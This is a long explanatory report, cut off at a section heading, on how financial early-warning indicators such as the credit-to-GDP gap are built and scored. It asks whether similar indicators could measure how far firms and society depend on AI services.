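# Early-warning indicators for systemic crises and their use for AI dependence

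## What is an early-warning indicator, and what is AI dependence?

An early-warning indicator is a measured quantity that tends to reach unusual values early enough before a crisis for someone to act. Central banks and other financial authorities use such indicators to judge whether a banking system is becoming fragile. The best known is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far the ratio of private credit to national output is above or below its long-run trend. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which the world's central banks own, has tracked this gap for years. Its *Early warning indicators* (2016) lists the gap beside similar measures for house prices and the cost of servicing debt.

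AI dependence is the extent to which people, organisations or a whole society could not keep up essential functions if AI failed or its suppliers withdrew it. Nobody has yet built an indicator of it that is as well established as the credit-to-GDP gap is for banking crises. It is unclear whether anyone could, because banking indicators are based on a long history of crises, and AI dependence has not yet caused a crisis that could provide similar evidence.

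### Crises, triggers and vulnerabilities

A systemic crisis is a failure that spreads through a whole system and stops it doing its job. For example, many banks might stop lending at once, leaving sound businesses unable to pay wages. A single bank's failure is not systemic if its customers can move to another bank. Official definitions vary, but they include harm beyond the financial system. The European Central Bank (ECB), as cited in the Croatian National Bank's *Systemic risks* (2024), describes instability so widespread that it impairs the financial system and endangers growth and welfare. The International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI), in *Systemic Risk*, requires the potential for "serious negative consequences for the real economy". By that standard, an AI company's bankruptcy would be a systemic crisis only if it had serious wider effects, such as bringing payments or hospitals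 to a halt.

A trigger is the shock that sets off a crisis. A vulnerability is a lasting weakness that makes the system likely to fail when a shock comes. Bernanke (2013) used the crisis of 2007–09 to distinguish the two in *Monitoring the Financial System*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Federal Reserve. A prominent trigger was the losses on subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit. The subprime market was fairly small, and in a sturdier system its collapse would have done little harm beyond the losses to some investors. But the system was already vulnerable because financial firms had borrowed heavily, and many had paid for long-term assets with money that their creditors could withdraw at short notice.

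Bernanke contrasted this with the fall in share prices in 2000 and 2001. Those losses were also large, but they were spread across many holders and caused no widespread systemic disruption. The mortgage losses hit critical parts of the financial system, where complex financial instruments amplified them.

He also admitted that neither the Federal Reserve nor economists in general had predicted the crisis. He argued that shocks of one kind or another are inevitable, so the useful work is to find and repair the weaknesses. The Federal Reserve still takes this approach. According to its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), shocks are inherently difficult to predict, but officials can monitor vulnerabilities as they build up or recede. The Federal Reserve tracks four kinds of vulnerability: high asset prices, heavy borrowing by businesses and households, heavy borrowing inside the financial sector,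 and funding that investors can withdraw suddenly.

Tracking vulnerabilities rather than triggers is also useful because a single vulnerability makes many different shocks dangerous, so fixing it protects against all of them. A bank with more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, is safer in both a property crash and a war. Predicting triggers is less broadly useful, since being able to predict mortgage losses doesn't help predict a war or a pandemic. Fixing vulnerabilities also takes time. Banks build capital from profits or by selling new shares, and both are hard once a panic has begun, so a vague warning three years ahead is more useful than an exact date a week ahead.

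*What do EWIs tell us?* (BIS, 2018) counts a warning from an early-warning indicator (EWI) as correct if a crisis starts at any time in the following three years. The BIS thinks it unrealistic to expect the indicators to predict the timing precisely. Some warnings come five or six years early, and others are not followed by a crisis because the imbalance corrects itself.

Macroprudential policy is regulation aimed at the safety of the financial system as a whole. Older, microprudential supervision examines firms one at a time and can miss dangers that arise only from how they interact. For example, it is sensible for one bank to sell assets to raise cash in a bad week, but if every bank does so in the same week, prices collapse, all of them lose money and some become insolvent. Inspections of each bank a month earlier might have found nothing wrong.

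### Leading indicators and signs of stress

Early-warning indicators are leading indicators, meaning that they change before a crisis begins. Coincident indicators, such as the number of banks that failed this month or a sudden jump in the interest rates that risky companies must pay, change as the crisis happens. A central bank badly needs these figures during a crisis, but by then it is too late to build up capital. Some measures change even later. Bernanke noted that regulatory capital ratios, which measure a bank's cushion against losses, tend to be backward-looking and can be slow to reflect a rapid change in a firm's condition.

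Leading and coincident measures can also point in opposite directions. The corporate bond spread is the extra interest that companies pay over what the government pays. When it jumps sharply, investors are frightened and stress is already under way. A very low spread would register as calm on a stress gauge, yet in May 2026 the Federal Reserve reported low spreads as part of its evidence that asset prices were high, which it treats as a vulnerability. Bernanke suspected that calm can itself cause trouble, since people in financial markets seem to take greater risks when conditions have been stable for a while. House prices can mislead in a different way, because their gap above trend tends to close before a crisis starts. An official who looked only at the latest figure would see an improvement as the crisis approached, so the BIS also looks at readings from the preceding years.

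In these terms, AI dependence is a vulnerability. An outage, a cyberattack or a supplier's decision to withdraw a model is a trigger. A count of outages, or of the businesses that had to close during one, is a coincident measure. A leading indicator would have to show, while AI services are still working, how much harm a failure would do. Bernanke's worry about calm also seems to apply to AI, because managers have little reason to keep paying for an alternative to a service that almost never fails.

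### Using AI and depending on it

Suppose two insurance companies each pass 80 per cent of their customers' questions to the same AI assistant. Firm A has kept a contact centre with enough trained staff to take all the calls, and a few times a year it turns the assistant off for a day to check that they still can. Firm B closed its contact centre once the assistant was working well. If the assistant goes down for a week, Firm A's customers wait longer than usual and the firm pays a lot of overtime, while Firm B's customers cannot report a flood or find out whether their policy covers it. Only Firm B depends on the assistant, though a survey of AI use would find no difference between the two firms.

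Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, works through a similar case, a financial firm whose contact centre could absorb the load of its AI assistant. He sorts each use of AI by two properties. One is criticality, how much harm follows if the service stops or errs. The other is how easily the firm could carry on without it, for which he has three classes:

- *Substitutable*: the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
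- *Degradable*: the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI path, such as manual work or a fixed set of rules.
- *Irreducible*: there is no viable fallback, and the service goes down with the AI.

Firm A's assistant is degradable and Firm B's is irreducible. In Shelby's view, the main danger for a firm like A is that managers will be tempted to shrink the contact centre until it can no longer handle the load, rather than that the assistant will fail. Firm A would then become like Firm B without changing how much AI it uses.

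Shelby's classes put two abilities on one scale, but they are distinct. Substitutability, in the narrower sense, is how quickly and cheaply a user can move from one AI service to another. Fallback capacity is the ability of people and organisations to do the work without AI. Many firms claim to have fallback capacity, but Shelby is sceptical and calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has dismantled the manual process or let it deteriorate. He counts human oversight as protection only if there are enough people, they can still do the job without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. A firm's productivity figures won't show that it is losing fallback capacity. According to *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025), this capacity is eroding if output with AI rises while people's unaided performance weakens, and the business may look better than ever while this happens.

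This is why adoption figures cannot show whether firms depend on AI. A Bank of England survey that Shelby cites found in 2024 that around three quarters of British financial firms already used AI, but that figure would be the same whether the firms were all like Firm A or all like Firm B. Mortgage data before 2007 had a similar problem. In Bernanke's account, the aggregate figures accurately showed how fast Americans were borrowing against their homes, but not how far lending standards had fallen.

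### What people depend on

Firm B might depend only on its supplier. If its software works with only one company's model, the service stops when that company has an outage or withdraws the model, even though rival models are running normally. The remedy is largely technical. Shelby recommends a layer of software between a firm's applications and the model, so that engineers can replace one provider with another. A firm can add this layer itself, but it cannot see how many other firms rely on the same provider, and several firms that each made a reasonable choice may all lose service at the same time. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers amplifies operational risk for companies and public authorities.

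A firm that can change AI supplier in an hour may still depend on AI in general. Switching doesn't help if the suppliers all fail together, perhaps because they rent the same data centres, or if the only provider still running fails because too many customers switch to it. The firm then needs people or simpler software that can do the work. A backup that protects one firm may not protect a country. If a hundred insurers all plan to hire the same temporary staff in an emergency, each plan looks sound to an inspector, but most will fail. Bank regulators turned to macroprudential policy because of the same problem.

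People can also depend on AI for decisions that they no longer know how to check. This is harder to notice because nothing stops working. Shelby gives the example of a lender that uses a model to decide on credit applications and gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model still scores every application on time and every availability measure looks normal, but its decisions become steadily less suited to the applicants. An experienced loan officer might notice. If the lender has none left, its emergency plan for outages won't help, because there is no outage to trigger it. A second supplier helps only if someone can tell which of two conflicting answers is right. Even coincident indicators may not detect the problem. This kind of dependence is also one route to gradual disempowerment, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes as a loss of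 human agency that can happen through accumulated delegation and dependence, without any single disaster.

### Warnings without a record

Officials have reason to trust the credit-to-GDP gap because researchers can compare its past values with dozens of banking crises, counting how often it was high before a crisis and how often it was high when no crisis followed. They use the same comparison to set the threshold above which a reading counts as a warning. But the evidence is thin. Crises are too rare for any one country's history to support its own thresholds, so the BIS uses common thresholds for all countries.

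There are no past crises of AI dependence to pool. If a government learned that 40 per cent of its essential services had no working alternative to AI, nobody could say from experience whether trouble starts at 20 per cent or at 70, or whether the percentage matters much less than which services they are. Shelby faces a smaller version of this problem within a single firm. He sets his tiers by judgement and leaves to future work a numerical score that would allow thresholds to be "calibrated rather than asserted".

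Early-warning indicators in finance also leave some risks out. The BIS's indicators cover only the vulnerabilities that accompany booms in credit and property. AI dependence is both new and hard to quantify, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges that its framework may miss risks of either kind.

Still, turning the assistant off for a day would be enough to show that Firm B is in trouble, even if nobody has seen it fail. The main question is how far such evidence can replace a record of crises. This report starts with the banking method, including how economists build and score the credit-to-GDP gap and how well it has done on crises that were not used to design it. It then covers the event that an AI-dependence indicator should predict, the existing measures of AI use, supplier concentration and lost skill, and the case for combining them into one index. Next, it covers outages, forced withdrawals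 and other substitutes for the missing crises. It ends with what an authority should do with a warning when nobody knows how often such warnings are right.

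## How is the credit-to-GDP gap built, and how are its warnings scored?

Lending tends to grow unusually fast in the years before a banking crisis. But fast lending growth alone is a poor warning, because it also occurs in healthy economies where many people are taking out their first mortgages. The credit-to-GDP gap is meant to distinguish these cases by comparing each country's ratio of private debt to GDP with its own past.

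### Credit, output and the trend

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the official method for calculating the gap. The Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from the major economies, developed the method for Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2007–09 financial crisis.

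The calculation starts with all the debt of households and non-financial firms, including bonds and loans from domestic banks, foreign banks and other lenders. The Committee wanted a broad measure because banks can suffer in the bust after a lending boom even if other lenders financed much of the boom. A measure of bank loans alone might also have encouraged banks to shift lending to other parts of the financial system. The measure excludes government debt because it tends to fall in good times and rise in bad ones, which would blur the cycle the indicator is meant to detect.

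Dividing this total by GDP gives the credit-to-GDP ratio. In the first quarter of 2006, British households and firms owed £1,708 billion and annual GDP was £1,271 billion, so the ratio was 134.3 per cent.

A high or rising ratio isn't alarming in itself, since people and firms tend to borrow more relative to their incomes as a country's financial system develops. The next step is therefore to estimate the ratio's long-run trend. The Committee uses the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool in macroeconomics that draws a smooth line through a bumpy series. Let $y_t$ be the ratio in quarter $t$ and $\tau_t$ the trend in that quarter. The filter picks the trend values that minimise

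$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\tau_t)^2+\lambda\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\big[(\tau_{t+1}-\tau_t)-(\tau_t-\tau_{t-1})\big]^2$$

The first sum grows as the trend moves away from the data. The second grows when the trend bends, because the square brackets contain the change in its slope from one quarter to the next. The smoothing factor $\lambda$ is the weight on the second sum. If $\lambda$ is zero, the trend equals the data and the gap is always zero, while a very large $\lambda$ makes the trend almost a straight line.

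Economists who study ordinary business cycles usually set $\lambda$ to 1,600 for quarterly data, but the credit gap uses 400,000, which gives a much stiffer line. Drehmann and Yetman (2018), in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, explain the larger number by the length of credit cycles, which last about four times as long as business cycles. A wave four times as long bends one sixteenth as sharply. The formula squares the bending, so $\lambda$ has to be 256 times as large to have the same effect, and 256 times 1,600 is 409,600, or roughly 400,000. This value also gave the best predictions when BIS economists tried several.

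The filter is also "one-sided", meaning that the trend for any quarter uses only data up to that quarter. To find the trend for the end of 1998, an analyst runs the filter on the data up to then and keeps only the last point of the line. She repeats this for each later quarter, adding one observation each time, and the official trend is the series of these last points. An ordinary, two-sided filter would use the figures for 2005 to help draw the trend for 1998, though officials in 1998 did not have them. The one-sided method still makes the indicator's past performance look slightly better than it would have been, because it uses today's revised statistics instead of the first estimates available at the time. *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises* (Drehmann, 2013) cites research showing that, at least for the United States, the revisions make no significant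 difference. Some economists reject this filter altogether, but it is still the official one.

The last step is to subtract the trend from the ratio. In early 2006 the British ratio was 134.3 per cent and its trend was 128.1 per cent, so the gap was 6.2 percentage points. Lof and Jylhä (2019) report in *Mind the Basel Gap* that the gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the ratio over the previous 16 quarters. A high gap therefore mostly means that private debt has grown much faster than the economy over the last four years.

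A one-sided trend needs many years of data before it becomes stable. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, tested this by computing the gap for the same series with and without its first five years. In simulated data, the two versions could differ by as much as 4 points after ten years, although the typical difference was under half a point. They support a rule of thumb that the gap needs at least ten years of data. A series on AI use that began in 2023 would not meet that minimum until 2033.

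### From the gap to a capital requirement

Supervisors use the gap to help set the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that banks build up during a lending boom and can use to absorb losses afterwards. Its size is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other assets with the riskier ones counted more heavily. The Basel rule turns the gap into a suggested buffer as follows:

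$$\text{buffer (per cent)}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the gap is 2 or less}\\[2pt] 2.5\times\dfrac{\text{gap}-2}{8} & \text{if the gap is between 2 and 10}\\[6pt] 2.5 & \text{if the gap is 10 or more}\end{cases}$$

A gap of 6 is halfway between 2 and 10, so the buffer is half of 2.5 per cent, or 1.25 per cent. A bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another £2.5 billion of capital.

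Basel III did not exist before the crisis of 2007, but the Committee's British figures show what the rule would have suggested.

| First quarter of | Ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap (points) | Suggested buffer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 121.4 | 121.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2005 | 127.3 | 124.3 | 3.0 | 0.31 |
| 2006 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31 |
| 2007 | 143.6 | 133.3 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
| 2008 | 152.5 | 139.4 | 13.1 | 2.5 |

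The Committee dates the British crisis from the third quarter of 2007. The gap first passed 2 points exactly three years earlier, and the buffer would have reached its maximum just before the crisis. The trend also rose by 18 points in these four years, because a backward-looking trend follows the data. If a boom lasts long enough, the trend catches up and the gap shrinks, even though borrowers still owe as much as before.

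The Committee chose 2 and 10 by looking at past crises. The lower threshold had to be low enough for the requirement to start at least two to three years before a major crisis, since banks get up to a year to raise the extra capital, but high enough that banks would need no extra capital in normal times. The upper threshold had to be low enough for the buffer to be full before the worst crises, such as Japan's in the 1990s and America's in 2007. Good results on those same crises therefore partly reflect how the thresholds were chosen. The thresholds are also in percentage points of GDP, so they are more lenient in countries with little debt. A country with a ratio of 50 per cent reaches a gap of 10 when its debt is 25 per cent above trend, while one with a ratio of 200 per cent reaches it when its debt is about 5 per cent above trend.

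Supervisors do not have to follow the rule. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) still requires them to calculate the gap and publish it regularly, but describes it as a starting point that need not dominate their decision. This is partly because the ratio can jump simply because GDP has fallen, and partly because the gap is a bad guide to when banks should be allowed to use the buffer. The British gap went on rising after the crisis began and reached 23.8 points in early 2009, when banks needed their capital to cover losses. *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) found that the gap was the best guide to building up the buffer, but that coincident measures such as credit spreads were better guides to releasing it.

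### Counting correct warnings and false alarms

Researchers usually score indicators with the signals method, which Drehmann traces to Kaminsky and Reinhart's 1999 work on banking and currency crises. Borio and Lowe applied the method to the credit gap in 2002 and were the first to show that the gap could predict banking crises.

The researcher picks a threshold and goes through the record of every country, quarter by quarter. If the gap is above the threshold, the signal is on. The BIS studies then check whether a crisis began in that country at any time in the next three years. There are four possible results:

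| | Crisis within three years | No crisis within three years |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap above threshold** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **Gap at or below threshold** | Missed crisis | Correctly quiet |

Two rates summarise the table. The prediction rate is the share of crises that a warning preceded, and the false-alarm rate is the share of calm quarters in which the signal was on. The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the prediction rate. If an indicator warns before 80 per cent of crises and in 20 per cent of calm quarters, its ratio is 20/80, or 25 per cent. An indicator whose warnings were unrelated to crises would have a ratio of about 100 per cent, because it would be on as often in calm quarters as before crises.

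The BIS calculates the prediction rate by counting crises and the false-alarm rate by counting quarters. A crisis counts as predicted if the gap is above the threshold in at least one quarter during the three years before it. Each quarter above the threshold without a crisis following counts as a false alarm, so a gap that stays there for five years without a crisis produces twenty. Researchers also have to decide how to treat the aftermath of a crisis, when the gap is often still high. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, leave out the two years after a crisis begins, arguing that it makes no sense to predict another one so soon.

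For AI dependence the left-hand column of the table is empty, so neither the prediction rate nor the noise-to-signal ratio exists.

### Total credit against bank credit

Drehmann used the signals method to test whether it matters who did the lending. Most earlier studies had counted only loans from domestic banks, which at the time supplied as little as 30 per cent of private credit in the United States. Using a new BIS database, he compared a gap based on bank credit with one based on total credit. His sample covered 33 crises in 39 advanced and emerging economies, with data starting in 1970 at the earliest.

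| Threshold (points) | Crises predicted: bank credit (%) | Crises predicted: total credit (%) | Noise-to-signal ratio: bank credit (%) | Noise-to-signal ratio: total credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 91 | 46 | 48 |
| 4 | 76 | 85 | 36 | 41 |
| 6 | 73 | 82 | 26 | 33 |
| 8 | 58 | 79 | 24 | 26 |
| 10 | 48 | 70 | 21 | 22 |

Total credit predicted more crises than bank credit at every threshold, with similar noise-to-signal ratios. The difference was largest at a threshold of 10, where total credit predicted 23 of the 33 crises and bank credit predicted 16. Britain before 2007 shows why, because much of the boom there came from securitisation, in which lenders bundle loans and sell them to investors. The gap for total credit rose clearly from the early 2000s, while the gap for bank credit showed no large build-up.

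Total credit's advantage over bank credit looks smaller when the two gaps are compared at the same noise-to-signal ratio instead of the same threshold. The ratio is 26 per cent for bank credit at a threshold of 6 and for total credit at a threshold of 8. At those thresholds, the bank credit gap predicted 73 per cent of crises and the total credit gap predicted 79 per cent, a difference of only two crises out of 33. With so few crises, each one changes the prediction rate by three percentage points.

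The false-alarm rate is the noise-to-signal ratio multiplied by the prediction rate. For total credit at a threshold of 2, that is 48 per cent of 91 per cent, or about 44 per cent. Basel III suggests that banks start building capital at this threshold, which countries therefore exceeded in almost half of all calm quarters. At a threshold of 10, the false-alarm rate was about 15 per cent.

Drehmann argues that some of these errors are less serious than they seem. In several countries, including Britain before its last two crises, warnings began four or five years ahead. The early ones count as false under the three-year rule, even though a crisis followed. Germany's gap was high around 2000 and no crisis followed, but German banks came under enough stress in the early 2000s that extra capital would have been useful.

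Drehmann also defends some of the misses. German banks got into trouble in 2007 mainly because of losses in the United States and Ireland, which would not show up in a measure of borrowing inside Germany. In the Basel Committee's figures, Germany's credit-to-GDP ratio was about 11 percentage points below trend the year before. When Drehmann excluded the German, Swedish and Swiss crises of 2007 and 2008, which all came from abroad, the results improved slightly.

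These are reasonable points about particular countries, but using them too freely is risky. The three-year limit is somewhat arbitrary, but some limit is necessary. Banking crises tend to occur every 20 to 25 years, so a warning with no time limit is almost sure to come true eventually.

### How often a warning is right

A prediction rate of 70 per cent means that warnings preceded 70 per cent of crises. An official who has just received a warning needs a different figure, the share of warnings that are followed by a crisis. That share also depends on how common crises are.

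Suppose there are 1,000 country-quarters, each being one country's reading for one quarter, and 100 of them fall in the three years before a crisis. With a threshold of 10 and Drehmann's figures for total credit:

- The 100 quarters before a crisis produce 70 correct warnings.
- The 900 calm quarters produce about 139 false alarms, since the false-alarm rate is 15.4 per cent.
- Of the 209 warnings, 70 are right, which is about one in three.

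A threshold of 2 would produce 91 correct warnings and about 393 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in five would be correct.

This treats the share of crises predicted as if it were a share of quarters. Drehmann's 70 per cent means that the gap passed 10 at least once before 70 per cent of crises, possibly in only a few of the twelve quarters. In that case there would be fewer than 70 correct warnings, and one in three would be an overestimate.

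The same calculation is quicker in odds, using the noise-to-signal ratio. Before the warning, the odds that a quarter falls shortly before a crisis are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Dividing them by the noise-to-signal ratio of 0.22 raises them to about 1 to 2. A warning from the gap is therefore very informative, since it multiplies the odds of a crisis by four or five, but the odds stay below even because they started low.

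How common crises are matters as much as the quality of the indicator. If a country has a crisis every 20 years, 12 of every 80 quarters fall in the three years before one, or 15 per cent instead of 10. Warnings from the same gap and threshold would then be right about 45 per cent of the time. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann (2018), in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, offer a rule of thumb of around 50 per cent from their sample, but caution that this figure depends much more on the choice of sample than their thresholds do. Nobody knows how common crises of AI dependence will be, so even with an indicator whose noise-to-signal ratio was known, we could not estimate how likely one was.

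### Scoring an indicator at every threshold

Each figure so far was calculated at a particular threshold. An indicator might look bad only because the researcher chose a poor threshold, so economists also score indicators across all thresholds, using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Engineers developed the curve in the Second World War to analyse radar signals, according to *Evaluating EWIs with the AUC* (2014). Radar operators faced a similar trade-off, since a more sensitive set picked up more aircraft but also gave more false alarms.

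To draw the curve, a researcher starts with a threshold so high that the indicator never exceeds it, which makes both the prediction rate and the false-alarm rate zero. She then lowers the threshold in steps, plotting the prediction rate against the false-alarm rate at each one, until the signal is always on and both rates are 100 per cent. A useless indicator produces a diagonal line, because lowering its threshold raises both rates equally. The curve for a good indicator rises steeply at first, because it predicts many crises at thresholds that give few false alarms.

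*Evaluating EWIs* (2018), a BIS explainer, illustrates this with the United Kingdom, which had crises in 1991 and 2007. With a threshold of 9 points, the British gap predicts both crises but also gives some false alarms. Raising the threshold to 11.5 removes some of the false alarms and still predicts both crises. Above 11.5, the indicator misses the 2007 crisis and the prediction rate drops to 50 per cent. Lowering the threshold below 9 only adds false alarms, since both crises are already predicted. With only two crises to predict, Britain's curve has just three levels, at 0, 50 and 100 per cent.

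A researcher with only British data would choose a threshold of 11.5, and the indicator would look excellent. But that threshold would depend entirely on how high Britain's gap happened to be before one crisis, which is why the BIS pools countries. A threshold of 9 works best for all of them together, and the curve for the whole sample is much smoother.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the whole curve in one number. It is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for a perfect indicator, which would have some threshold that caught every crisis with no false alarms. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen quarter from before a crisis has a higher reading than a randomly chosen quarter from calm times. For comparison, Drehmann and Juselius cite an AUC of around 0.8 for a widely used blood test for prostate cancer.

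### Choosing a threshold

The AUC can rank indicators, but a supervisor who has to decide whether to act still needs a threshold. Choosing the one that minimises the noise-to-signal ratio doesn't work well. In Drehmann's table, both the ratio and the share of crises predicted keep falling as the threshold rises from 2 to 10. A researcher who looked only at the ratio might choose a threshold so high that the indicator rarely gave a false alarm but missed most crises. *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* partly blames measures such as this ratio for economists' lasting distrust of early-warning models.

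The BIS therefore requires a threshold to predict at least two thirds of crises, a condition Borio and Drehmann proposed in 2009. Among the thresholds that meet it, the BIS chooses the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. On the ROC curve, this is the point with the steepest line to the origin among those with a prediction rate of at least two thirds. In Drehmann's comparison, total credit met the condition at every threshold from 2 to 10, while bank credit failed it at 8 and 10.

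Aldasoro and colleagues applied the rule to 30 crises and arrived at a threshold of 9, which predicted 80 per cent of them with a noise-to-signal ratio of about 26 per cent. They treat a gap above 9 as a red alert. They also set an amber alert at 4, which catches at least 90 per cent of crises but gives more false alarms. They advise against reading much into whether a country is just above or below a threshold, because small changes in method can move the best threshold by a few points.

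The two-thirds condition is a convention. It is a stand-in for something that officials would ideally know, which is how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to respond to a false alarm. Alessi and Detken, in a 2009 working paper for the ECB, put this preference into the score itself through a loss function:

$$\text{loss}=\theta\times(\text{share of crises missed})+(1-\theta)\times(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

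The weight $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, and it is higher for an official who is more afraid of missing a crisis. Drehmann's figures for total credit show that the best threshold depends on this weight, even when the indicator and the history are the same. With equal weights, the best of his five thresholds is 8, where the loss is about 0.21. An official with a weight of 0.8 on missed crises should choose 2, and one with a weight of 0.3 should choose 10.

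The loss function can also show whether an indicator is worth using at all. The official with a weight of 0.8 could ignore the gap and require extra capital all the time. She would never miss a crisis, her false-alarm rate would be 100 per cent, and her loss would be 0.2. Using the gap with a threshold of 2 lowers it only to about 0.16, so for someone that worried about crises, requiring extra capital permanently is almost as good as relying on the best available warning.

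Drehmann and Juselius go a step further and derive the weights from costs. In their model, extra capital costs society an amount $R$ whether or not a crisis comes. A crisis costs $K$, and the extra capital prevents a fraction $\psi$ of that damage. If $p$ is the probability of a crisis, the best threshold is at the point where the slope of the ROC curve equals

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{R}{\psi K-R}$$

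The slope is how many percentage points the prediction rate gains for each extra point of false alarms. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a crisis has a probability of 10 per cent and costs 40, and that the buffer costs 1 and prevents a quarter of the damage. The buffer then saves 10 in a crisis, or 9 after its own cost. The odds against a crisis are 9 to 1, so the formula gives 9 × 1/9, or 1. The official should therefore keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra point of false alarms adds at least one point of prediction. In Drehmann's table, lowering it from 10 to 8 adds 9 points of prediction for about 5 points of false alarms. Lowering it again to 6 adds only 3 points for more than 6, so the official should stop at 8. If the buffer prevented more of the damage, or cost less, a lower threshold would be right.

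Nobody knows these costs well. Drehmann and Juselius cite simulations in which realistic values justified almost any preference, from caring almost only about missed crises to caring almost only about false alarms. They therefore compare indicators by AUC, which doesn't require weights.

### Timing and stability

Besides a high AUC, a supervisor needs an indicator whose warning comes at the right time. Drehmann and Juselius want it at least a year before the crisis, because banks have up to a year to raise the extra capital, statistics arrive late, and officials like to watch a trend before acting. But a warning more than five years ahead may come too early, because booms are popular and an official who restrains one for years while nothing goes wrong will face growing political pressure to stop.

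They also want the signal to be stable. An indicator that switches on and off from one quarter to the next leaves officials unsure whether to act, and one that switches off just before a crisis might lead them to think the danger has passed.

The usual scoring method can hide both problems, because it counts a warning as correct at any time within the chosen horizon. In their 2012 draft, which covered 27 economies and 25 crises, Drehmann and Juselius first scored four indicators over a five-year horizon. The AUC was 0.93 for the credit-to-GDP gap, 0.91 for the debt service ratio (the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments), 0.80 for the gap between property prices and their trend, and 0.75 for GDP growth. They then calculated a separate AUC for each of the 20 quarters before a crisis, counting only the warnings in that quarter as correct. By this measure, GDP growth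 was almost worthless. Its earlier score had come from the long horizon, which gave it many chances to be right.

The credit gap held up much better, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.84 throughout the five years. The debt service ratio was strongest just before a crisis, at close to 0.9, and weakened steadily at longer horizons. The property price gap did best two to three years ahead, then lost its value as prices levelled off or fell. In the published version, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, Drehmann and Juselius (2014) also found that the credit gap is the best indicator at longer horizons and the debt service ratio at shorter ones. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, who report these results for 26 countries, found that the credit gap was the best indicator from five to two years before a crisis.

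The later study by Aldasoro and colleagues found a similar pattern with somewhat lower scores:

| AUC before a crisis | 12 quarters | 8 quarters | 4 quarters | 1 quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Debt service ratio | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Property price gap | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The differences between the first two rows are not statistically significant. The scores come from only 19 crises, 12 of them part of the global crisis that began in 2007. The property price gap's final score of 0.43 is below that of a coin toss.

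The pattern makes economic sense because fast borrowing raises the credit gap immediately, while the repayments fall due over the following years and grow further if interest rates rise. By the time the debt service ratio is most informative, a bank would have little time left to raise capital. The credit gap is less precise at that stage, but it is already informative while there is still time to act, so it suits the buffer better.

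Drehmann and Tsatsaronis also require that officials understand a warning, because otherwise they are likely to ignore it. This requirement, which no statistic measures, is partly why Basel III relies on a single ratio and its trend, even though combinations of indicators score better.

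## How well do these indicators predict crises they were not fitted to?

The credit gap scores well partly because researchers tuned it to many of the crises used to test it. An out-of-sample test is stricter because it uses only crises that played no part in designing the indicator. It is also closer to the task officials face, which is to judge the risk of a future crisis.

### Predicting forward from a fixed date

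Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, ran such a test on 15 advanced economies that had 22 banking crises between 1970 and 2016. Their models estimate the probability that a crisis will begin 5 to 12 quarters later. The test has four steps:

1. Start in the third quarter of 2005 and set aside all later data.
2. Fit the model to the data that remain, and use the same data to choose the threshold for a warning.
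3. Enter that quarter's indicators for each country and record whether the model gives a warning.
4. Move forward one quarter, add the new data, and repeat until the end of 2016.

In step 2, a researcher working in early 2006 could not yet know whether a crisis would follow the 2004 readings within 12 quarters. She could therefore fit her model only to readings up to early 2003, plus any later ones that a crisis had already followed.

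The standard model in this field is the logit, which converts a weighted sum of the indicators into the probability of a crisis. Beutel and colleagues compared it with several machine-learning methods, including the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the data by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether credit growth is above a certain figure. A forest can fit almost any pattern in past data, including accidental ones.

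The random forest had an AUC of 0.999 on the data it was fitted to. It flagged all 171 pre-crisis quarters and gave false alarms in only 16 of 1,609 calm ones. In the forward test, its AUC was 0.521, barely better than chance, and it flagged 10 of 60 pre-crisis quarters. The logit had a much lower AUC on the historical data, 0.810, but scored 0.852 in the forward test. It flagged 45 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters and gave false alarms in 35 of 241 calm ones.

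The forest had overfitted, meaning that it had learned the peculiarities of individual crises as well as what they had in common. Beutel and colleagues use an example to explain why a near-perfect fit is suspicious. Suppose the true probability of a crisis is 80 per cent in half of all cases and 20 per cent in the other half. Someone who knew the exact probability in each case would still be wrong a fifth of the time. A model that is almost never wrong about the past must therefore have fitted some of the chance variation in the data.

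Simple models can also fail the forward test. A logit model using only GDP, inflation, interest rates and investment was somewhat informative on the historical data. In the forward test, an official who weighted missed crises and false alarms equally would have done better to ignore it.

### Simple models against machine learning

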